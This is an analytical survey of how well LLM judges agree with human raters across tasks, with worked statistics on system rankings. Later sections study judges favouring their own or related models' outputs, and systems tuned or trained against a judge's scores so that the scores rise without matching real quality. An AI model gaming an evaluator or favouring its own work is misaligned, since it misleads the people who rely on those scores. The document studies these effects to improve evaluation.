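### The property judged, the raters and the origin of the text

No model was best at judging everything. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had the highest correlations with human judgments for acceptability and verbosity, while two openly available Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a text is. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of using one model, usually from the GPT family, to rate every quality of a text.

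For graded ratings, every model matched non-experts better than experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that LLMs also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards, but they call this speculative. The comparison is also between different data sets, so the experts may have rated harder material. On one set of chatbot conversations rated by both groups, GPT-4o's kappa was almost the same with each (−0.20 with experts and −0.22 with crowdworkers).

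Every model also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs favour machine output, but a lower correlation doesn't show that, because a judge can rank machine texts badly without scoring them too high. The tasks also differ, since rating how plausible a reply is in a recorded phone call has little in common with rating a machine translation. A fairer test would have people and machines write the same kind of text, as in the short-story study described below.

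### Judging with and without a known answer

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges*, chose a task because people rarely disagree on it. Nine LLMs answered 400 trivia questions. Eleven LLMs and two simple text-matching programs then marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers. Individual people matched the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time.

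The main measure was Scott's π, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels. People scored 0.96 on it, and the best judge, Llama-3 70B, scored about 0.88. Llama-3 8B scored only 0.59, even though its raw agreement with people was well above 80%.

Thakur and colleagues compared the share of answers that judges and humans marked correct for each of the nine models. Even the best judges differed from humans by up to 5 percentage points, and judges with more than 90% raw agreement could be off by more than 10. Weak judges accepted many more wrong answers, while the best judges more often erred by rejecting right ones. Some judges rejected answers that matched the reference word for word.

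Thakur and colleagues conclude that since LLM judges still differ from people on such a simple task, they should be used with caution on harder ones. That is reasonable, but the kappa of 0.88 is higher than any in Bavaresco's results, so the study equally shows how much having a known answer helps.

The same holds for legal questions when the judge has an official answer to compare with. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it was accurate but not specific enough. In only 0.9% did the judge accept an answer that people rejected. From these figures, chance agreement is

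0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553

which gives a kappa of (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. Two human raters reached 0.88 with each other. The judge's strictness also lowers GPT-4o's overall result, from 72.0% correct according to people to 62.1%.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much of this success comes from the reference. On 500 pairs with a fixed right answer, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Part of the gain is mechanical, since a correct answer often repeats the reference. With the reference, the judge wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers, which implies it caught about 88% of the wrong ones.

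The study concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence of benefit. On 310 summaries, a judge given a reference marked correct sentences as wrong more often, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and p = 0.133). Translation results are mixed. A reference helped TASER on single segments at WMT25 but helped GPT-4 in only one of Kocmi and Federmann's three language pairs.

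Judges without a reference also tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. The ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. The study attributes the high ratings to most responses looking strong in isolation, and notes that showing two side by side can help. This experiment did not test agreement with people, but a judge that rates almost everything highly can't reproduce many of the distinctions people make.

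### Healthcare

Doctors' notes, medical advice and counselling replies rarely have one correct wording, and the experts best placed to judge them are expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 and compares LLM judges' agreement with experts on three measures.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
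| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The lowest correlations come mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts rated on several criteria at once. For example, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.48 on counselling replies rated on five subjective aspects of safety, while GPT-4 reached 0.92 on a test modelled on practical exams in clinical skills. Agreement rates were also lower for counselling (0.73) than for checking 13,290 statements in accounts of hospital stays (0.89).

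Agreement depends on more than the subject. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.94 with experts on behaviour, one of the criteria for psychosocial safety. The lowest agreement rate, 0.66, came from a tightly structured task in which GPT-5.2 labelled links between medical terms as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. A rate of 0.66 is a better result with four labels than with two, because there are more ways to disagree. Small changes to the material can also affect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

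The definition of agreement can affect the measured rate as much as the task does. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first criterion is easy to meet when experts disagree, because almost any verdict will match at least one of theirs.

Each row of the table covers at most a tenth of the 134 studies. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a judge that worked than one that failed, so the medians probably overstate how well LLM judges agree with humans.

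### Dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared how experts and lay people judged the same answers. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten experts in the field (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay people and GPT-4 then picked the better answer to each request, with no option to call a tie.

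| Who is compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts and other experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more than with experts in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because companies train models mostly on lay people's preferences. The experts' written reasons also suggest that they were judging something different. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a patient.

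The numbers are less reliable than the explanations. All the rates for GPT-4 in the table are multiples of 4%, which suggests one combined verdict for each of the 25 requests. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the outcome on one request in each field, and the gap between experts and lay people is four requests in dietetics and five in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report that this gap is highly significant, but with 25 requests per field it can't be unless the test counted each person's vote as independent evidence.

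The results for specific qualities are even less reliable, since each rests on about ten judgments. Agreement on accuracy was 56% in dietetics and 80% in mental health. Agreement on clarity in mental health fell from 70% to 40% when GPT-4 acted as an expert, which is a drop from about seven matching judgments to about four.

### Law exams

Exam answers in law are long and open-ended, but examiners have detailed criteria. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini marked solutions to German law cases on ten criteria, comparing each with a reference solution. To check its marks, the researchers had three people mark each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it.

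The judge's marks correlated with the average human mark at 0.76, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. On average, it was neither harsher nor more lenient than people, but its mark for a single solution typically differed from the human average by 10.8 points out of 100. The highest and lowest of the three human marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

Agreement was highest on whether the answer reached the right result and identified the legal issues, and lowest on terminology and formal correctness. One might expect partly the opposite from a judge that attends only to surface features. The model solution may help, since it contains the result and the issues the judge should look for.

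The judge did worse on solutions written by language models, where the correlation was 0.64. With so few solutions, a gap between 0.76 and 0.64 could easily be chance. But all six judges also did worse on model-written solutions when *BenGER* tested whether each could replace one of the human reviewers. Two of the six passed that test on human-written solutions. The test involved only five reviewers, and the researchers treat the two passes as promising but not established.

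An LLM judge's mark can be close to the human average without resolving the disagreement among the humans. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam essay 1, 7 and 8 marks, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5 or 6. The essay reached an acceptable conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law. The examiner who gave 1 mark treated that omission as nearly fatal, while the LLM judges treated it as a modest flaw. The LLM judges' marks were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, though no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7.

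### Short stories

Some of the weakest agreement between LLM judges and people is on fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared an LLM judge with people on 200 short stories. Members of a Reddit writing forum wrote 100 of them. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote 20 each, using different prompts from the same forum.

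The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions: authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. The researchers requested each score separately so that one wouldn't influence the next, and they repeated the whole process three times. The human standard was 441 sets of ratings from 115 people, an average of 2.2 per story. The researchers didn't tell the people or the judge who had written each story.

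| Dimension | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

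People rated the two groups of stories about equally, with significant differences only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine stories. The judge scored the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven dimensions. On six of them it gave every machine story full marks, so those scores did not distinguish good machine stories from bad ones.

The judge did a little better at ranking the 100 human-written stories. Kendall's τ-b was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, perhaps because detail is easy to spot in the text. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The correlations for surprise, effectiveness, novelty and usefulness weren't significant.

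Tutone and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are fundamentally unreliable for assessing creativity without people, and that such judges strongly favour machine-written stories. The first claim holds for Llama-3.3 with the prompt they used, but they tested no other judge, so their results don't establish it for LLM judges in general. They also acknowledge that they could not examine whether the bias differs between models. Llama-3.3 is older than all five models whose stories it judged.

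The judge's prompt may partly explain its generous scores. People rated stories from poor to excellent, but the judge's instructions defined 5 as clear and strong evidence of the quality being rated. Under that definition, a competent story with plenty of detail could earn a 5 for elaboration without being excellent. The template also had no separate place for the writing prompt, although a story's usefulness depends on how well it answers that prompt.

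The judge favored machine stories more on some qualities than on others. On novelty, it put them 0.70 points ahead, while people put them 0.15 ahead. On overall creativity, the judge's gap was 0.10 and the human gap was 0.11. The judge's creativity gap was statistically significant and the human one wasn't, because the judge's scores varied so little. The pattern is at most a preference for machine writing in general, not self-preference as Tutone and colleagues describe it, because no Llama model wrote any of the stories.

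The human ratings also had problems. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so some raters may have been judging its prose. Each story also had only two ratings, which is very few for such a subjective task. If a single rater's reliability were 0.3, the highest possible Pearson correlation under the human ceiling formulas would be about 0.70, or a Kendall's correlation of roughly 0.5. Noise in the ratings could then explain much of the gap between 0.31 and a perfect score, but not a result of 0.01.

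### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence concerns English, and Bavaresco and colleagues included other languages only in translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate test of broader abilities, in which LLMs judged open-ended answers in 10 languages, summaries of customer reviews in 14, and translations for 16 languages or language pairs.

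The judges scored answers and summaries using the same instructions as the human raters, rating each criterion separately from 1 to 7. Answers had three criteria (following the instructions, naturalness and coherence), and summaries had four (faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence). Native speakers edited the test questions to sound natural, so they were not simply translations from English. Of the 100 questions for open-ended answers, 46 mentioned something specific to a language or country. Kocmi and colleagues found large variation between tasks and languages across the whole test, and list the reliability of evaluation among the remaining problems. Lavie and colleagues similarly found that handling many different languages remained a major challenge for the translation measures at WMT25.

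A judge can also give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. The consistency of a judge's verdicts across languages, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged only about 0.3. High consistency wouldn't show that a judge agrees with people, since it could be wrong in every language. But if people would give the same verdict whatever the language, a judge whose verdict changes must be wrong in at least one. A check against human ratings in English is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge will do in another language, such as Egyptian Arabic.

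### Which tasks have high agreement

The table collects results from these settings, using the best judge or a typical one as each study reports it.

| Setting | Source | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers, with reference | Thakur and colleagues | Scott's π | about 0.88 |
| Legal questions, with official answer | *Beyond Case Law* | agreement rate | 88.3% |
| Following instructions, ordinary cases | Bavaresco and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.84 |
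| Steps of mathematical reasoning | Bavaresco and colleagues | Spearman | 0.82 |
| German law exams, with model solution | *BenGER* | Pearson | 0.76 |
| Healthcare, median of 13 studies | *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* | Pearson or Spearman | 0.69 |
| Mental health advice, experts | Szymanski and colleagues | agreement rate, no ties | 60% |
| Chat replies | Bavaresco and colleagues | Spearman | 0.26 |
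| Short stories, elaboration | Tutone and colleagues | Kendall's τ-b | 0.31 |
| Short stories, surprise | Tutone and colleagues | Kendall's τ-b | 0.01 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Bavaresco and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | −0.24 |

Values on different measures can't be ranked against each other. The 60% agreement on mental health advice is a kappa of only 0.20 if the two verdicts are equally common. The 0.31 for elaboration in short stories is a Kendall's correlation, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.47 if scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and ties are ignored. The judge of short stories may therefore have done better on elaboration than the judge of mental health advice did overall, even though 60% looks twice as good as 0.31.

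Agreement tends to be high when the task has a known correct answer, or when the judge can check the text for something specific, such as whether a summary contradicts its article. It tends to be low when the judgment depends on a reader's reaction, such as surprise or engagement, or on a professional's sense of what could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for known answers, because *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* changed what the judge was shown and kept the pairs the same. The rest of the pattern comes mainly from comparing different data sets, which also differ in their judges, raters and spread of quality. The pattern has clear exceptions, including the poor result for labelling medical terms and the excellent one for behaviour in psychosocial safety. It is a useful guide to where a judge is likely to fail, but it is not consistent enough to predict the agreement rate on a new task.

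## Why judges rank systems better than they score single texts

Most of the weak results on stories, safety and chat replies concern single texts. GPT-4's clearest success in translation was ranking whole systems, and Lavie and colleagues found a similar split at WMT25. A judge can rank systems well even if it scores individual texts poorly, because averaging over many texts cancels out most of its mistakes. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for one system's writing, so a judge that is right about most texts can still get a close ranking wrong.

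### What averaging removes

Write the judge's score for a text by system A as

score = quality + c + b_A + e

Here c is the judge's general strictness or leniency, which is the same for every system. The term b_A is the amount by which the judge overrates or underrates system A's texts on average. The error e differs from text to text and averages zero. Now let systems A and B answer the same n requests, and subtract B's average score from A's:

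judged difference = true difference + (b_A − b_B) + random error

The judge's strictness cancels out when we compare the two systems' scores. The random error has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the judged difference on a single request, so judging four times as many texts halves it. The judge's preference, b_A − b_B, stays the same size however many texts it reads.

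Suppose A is better than B by 0.2 points and σ is 1.5. The chance that the judge puts A first is

Φ[(0.2 + b_A − b_B) × √n / 1.5]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives this chance for a judge with no preference and for one that prefers B by 0.3 points.

| Texts per system | No preference | Prefers B by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 47% |
| 20 | 72% | 38% |
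| 200 | 97% | 17% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

On a single request, the two judges are hard to tell apart, and neither does much better than chance. With 2,000 texts, one is almost always right, but the biased one is almost always wrong because the larger sample averages out the random errors that sometimes led it to the right answer.

The formula assumes that errors on different texts are independent. If the 2,000 texts all answer variations on the same 20 requests, the judge may repeat its mistakes across many texts, which would make the test only as precise as a much smaller one.

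In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, six judges marked solutions by the same 12 systems. Some judges were stricter than others, which changed how many solutions passed but had little effect on the order of the systems. Because this compares the judges only with one another, it would not reveal a preference that all six shared.

### Averaging in the study of 25 models

The effect also appears outside translation, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, where item-level correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60. The table shows agreement for each trait, first on single responses and then on averages for each model. The single-response figures are intraclass correlations, which usually also fall when two raters use different parts of the scale.

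| Trait | Single responses | Model averages, same 300 responses | Model averages, judges on all 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Boldness gained most. The judges hardly agreed with people about which responses were bold, but they agreed moderately well about which models were.

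Averaging removes random error from the human ratings as well as the judges', so a low item-level correlation isn't always due to the judge. For guardedness, human ratings of a single response had a reliability of 0.43, which sets a ceiling of √0.43, or about 0.66, on the judges' correlation. The judges reached 0.60. For deference, they reached 0.14, well below the ceiling of about 0.45.

The last column covers more responses, but agreement is no higher and in some rows lower. When people and judges rate the same 300 responses, a model that happened to give a few unusually cautious answers looks cautious to both, which raises agreement even if the model isn't usually that cautious. When judges rate all 2,500 responses, those few answers affect their scores less than they affect the human ratings.

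The judges' average verbosity ratings correlated with the models' word counts at 0.87, while people's correlated at only 0.44. Noise in the human ratings could account for most of this gap, because their averages had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that raises the human correlation to 0.44/√0.31, or about 0.79. The study treats the gap as an example of the known tendency of LLM judges to confuse length with other qualities, which would be a consistent error that averaging doesn't remove.

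### Five judges on the same votes

A more direct test needs human verdicts and a human ranking from the same comparisons. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine chatbots and had five LLMs judge the same pairs of answers, each in both orders. One of their preregistered predictions was that the judges would agree poorly with single votes but rank the chatbots well, with a median Kendall's correlation above 0.8.

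Only the first half of the prediction came true. The median correlation was 0.67. The last three columns show how each judge did on the 23 pairs of chatbots for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner.

| Judge | Kappa, single votes | Kendall's τ-b, ranking | Right winner | Wrong winner | No significant winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
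| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku behave like the unbiased judge in the worked example. A kappa of 0.30 is low, partly because Han and Kim kept only votes with a winner, so every tie the judge called counted as a disagreement. If Flash-Lite's verdicts were split evenly between the two positions, its kappa implies it matched the voter about 70% of the time when it chose a winner, which was enough to reach almost perfect conclusions about the chatbots.

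Luna matched the voter only about 54% of the time by the same calculation. It found the wrong winner in seven pairs, each by a statistically significant margin. Random errors alone would rarely produce even one such result, and with them Luna would mostly have found no winner.

Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each pair, to see how many were needed to reproduce the human result in at least 95% of samples. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. With human votes, eight pairs required 50 or more, so these judges' verdicts were less noisy than individual people's. Sonnet failed to reach 95% at any sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. More verdicts might have helped with a few close pairs, but not with those where most of the judge's verdicts went against the human result.

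A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's preferences. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies but made the same single mistake, so checking one against the other didn't reveal it. Requiring either of them to confirm Luna's conclusions removed six of Luna's seven errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. A majority vote of all five judges correlated with the human ranking at 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

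The study tested one prompt, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may not be typical of the model.

### Few or very unequal systems

A high system-level correlation can also come from an easy set of systems. Let S be the standard deviation of true quality across systems, and P the standard deviation of the judge's consistent preferences. If the preferences have nothing to do with quality, then even with unlimited texts the correlation between the judge's averages and true quality can't exceed

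S / √(S² + P²)

If P is 0.3 points, the limit is 0.96 when the systems differ widely (S = 1) and 0.71 when they are close (S = 0.3), even though the judge is equally biased in both cases.

Real test sets often include some very weak systems. In the WMT25 task for English to Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 as a judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations an average of 84.5 out of 100 and Mistral-7B's an average of 23.2. Almost any judge could rank those two systems correctly, and doing so greatly raises its Pearson correlation with human scores. Researchers can check for this effect by recalculating the correlation without the weakest systems.

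System-level correlations are also imprecise when they cover few systems. A correlation of 0.9 across five systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. Across 25 systems, the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.96. Scoring more texts per system doesn't narrow these intervals much, because their width depends mainly on the number of systems.

With only nine chatbots, Han and Kim could not tell random errors from consistent ones by the rankings alone. A correlation of 0.89 differs from one of 0.67 by the order of only four of the 36 possible pairs. When they simulated judges that had the real judges' rates of ties and agreement but made random mistakes, every real judge's ranking correlation fell within the simulated range. They could detect the consistent preferences only by comparing human and judge scores for each company's chatbots.

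### Recent research on self-preference

Of a judge's consistent errors, a preference for its own output most directly threatens a ranking, because the judge's maker often has a system in the contest. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that a judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers, so they use separate "gold" judgments to account for quality.

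Even with such a control, ordinary mistakes can look like favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues split a judge's bias towards itself into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × m

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and m is how often it rejects its own answer when it is better. Suppose a model's answers are better in 30% of comparisons, and as a judge it errs 20% of the time in each direction. The bias is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the model awards itself 38% of the wins instead of 30%, even though it doesn't favour itself. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%, but they don't change the order of the systems.

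After Roytburg's team corrected for this by substituting other models' wrong answers, the judge showed no self-preference or a slight preference against itself in 44% of their experiments.

A similar problem affects Han and Kim's figures. They measured how much higher each judge scored a company's chatbots than voters did, counting a win as 1 point and a tie as 0.5.

| Judge | Google chatbots | OpenAI chatbots | Anthropic chatbots |
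|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.110 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.081 | −0.019 | +0.101 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.091 | +0.002 | +0.072 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.114 | −0.074 | +0.245 |

Most of Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google, its maker, may not be self-preference, because Haiku, an Anthropic model, shows almost the same pattern. Voters put chatbots from Google and OpenAI in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three, and a judge less noisy than the voters would exaggerate those differences.

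That explanation doesn't work for Opus and Sonnet, which moved the Anthropic chatbots that voters liked least up the ranking. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, and both judges ranked it fourth. Self-preference could explain this, but Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured the Anthropic chatbots even more. The judges may all be rewarding something in the Anthropic chatbots' answers that Arena voters don't value.

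Other studies find self-preference after controlling for quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested nine judges, using expert human ratings of more than 5,000 responses as the measure of quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the ratings justified, and they also favoured responses from others in their own model families.

Hiding the names of the systems does little to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers, showing judges the names reduced it by about 8%, so most of the bias must come from the text. One theory is that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing only texts that were highly predictable to each judge. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference,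 the judges still scored 1.48 on coding problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. Predictability could explain most of the effect on health questions but not on code. The bias was stronger for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

Developers can avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge its own company's systems, as the study of 25 models did. However, this would have removed 31% to 63% of Han and Kim's comparisons, depending on the judge. It also wouldn't have prevented Luna's largest preference, which was for another company's chatbots.

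### Systems tuned to please the judge

Random error averages out only if the systems can't exploit it. Many translation systems write several candidates and keep the one that an automatic measure scores highest. That candidate is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high.

Suppose a judge's scores equal true quality plus an independent error, and correlate with quality at r. If a system keeps the highest-scoring candidate for every sentence, on average only r² of its apparent improvement is real, or a quarter when r = 0.5. In that case, if true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates then raises the average score by about 3.5 points and the average true quality by about 0.9. The remaining 2.6 points are errors that would have cancelled out in an ordinary test. After selection,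 they raise the system's score on nearly every sentence, so a larger test set doesn't average them out.

When a system is tuned with one judge, a different judge with unrelated errors would measure only the real gain. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used two LLM judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose among candidate translations from Chinese to English. Each judge scored the chosen translations higher than the system's normal output, but all the measures designed for translation scored them lower. Some of those measures may have biases of their own, so this doesn't prove that the translations got worse, though the scores from the judge used for tuning gave no sign of a possible problem.

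While human evaluation was under way, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presented an automatic ranking called AutoRank. For most languages, it gave equal weight to three trained neural measures and two LLM judges, GEMBA-ESA run on GPT-4.1 and on Command A. The WMT25 organisers warned that AutoRank might favour systems that use automatic measures to choose among candidate translations. They had included the LLM judges partly to reduce this bias, but some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward in training.

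The results for English to Czech show where the measures disagreed. MetricX penalises errors, so scores nearer zero are better.

| System | AutoRank (1 is best) | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 89.4 | 83.7 | −5.5 | 0.639 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 91.5 | 83.8 | −6.2 | 0.574 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 89.7 | 84.2 | −6.6 | 0.576 |

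Both LLM judges put Shy-hunyuan-MT slightly behind the other two, but the trained measures put it well ahead. The disagreement was wider for Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, while AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth.

The official results, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), are based on ratings by professional annotators. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) summarises them and counts the most wins for Gemini 2.5, followed by GPT-4.1. That order is closer to the LLM judges' than to AutoRank's, but it comes from a total across languages, so it doesn't settle the order for Czech. It also doesn't prove that tuning caused the difference, since the trained measures could overrate a system for other reasons. Combining five measures gave limited protection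 against overrating, whatever its cause, because, as the organisers note, trained measures tend to make similar errors.

### Which uses need which level

A leaderboard only has to put systems in the right order, so a judge with a modest item-level correlation can be good enough if the test has many varied texts. The main danger is that the judge has a consistent preference, and this danger grows as the systems get closer in quality. Item-level accuracy still helps, because a less noisy judge needs fewer texts, and it also matters when researchers combine the judge's scores with a small number of human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranked translation metrics by how much human work they save when comparing systems. The resulting order was closer to the metrics' ranking on single segments than to the usual system-level rankings.

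Filtering depends on how accurately the judge scores each text. A company that blocks unsafe replies, or a teacher who fails an essay, acts on one text and can't average out the judge's errors over 2,000. Running the judge several times on the same text reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't remove errors caused by the text itself. The judge's strictness also matters, as in the earlier example with a pass mark.

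Providing rewards for training is the most demanding use of a judge. The judge typically compares several answers from one model to the same request, so there are no large differences between systems to make the comparison easier. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) argues that in training, the reliability of individual judgments matters as much as overall agreement. Training also favors answers that the judge mistakenly scores too high, as choosing among candidates does, and it repeats the process over many rounds. A rising score from the judge that supplied the reward is therefore poor evidence of better writing, and developers need human ratings or a judge with different errors to measure the improvement.

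## Whether stronger judge models agree more with people

On the chat votes that Zheng and colleagues relied on, models from 2026 match people about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023, even though later models have become much better at recognising correct answers. GPT-4 had tracked human judgments better than GPT-3.5 in all three of the 2023 studies, which suggested that later models would close the rest of the gap.

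### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the widest test, collecting about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models made by nine companies. The models date from April 2024 to March 2026. They chose between two answers at a time on three benchmarks, which included MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that have human verdicts, and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

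Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built the third benchmark, *JudgeBench*, to test whether judges pick the correct answer rather than the one people prefer. They argue that human preference is a poor guide to correctness on hard questions, because raters short of time may choose the longer or more plausible answer. They took questions with checkable answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and coding contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since one model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models or on a preference for its own work. The 350 pairs were hard for the models of the time, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

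The table shows nine of Norman's 21 judges.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench, agreement rate | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 80.3% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
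| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.2% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 85.1% | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

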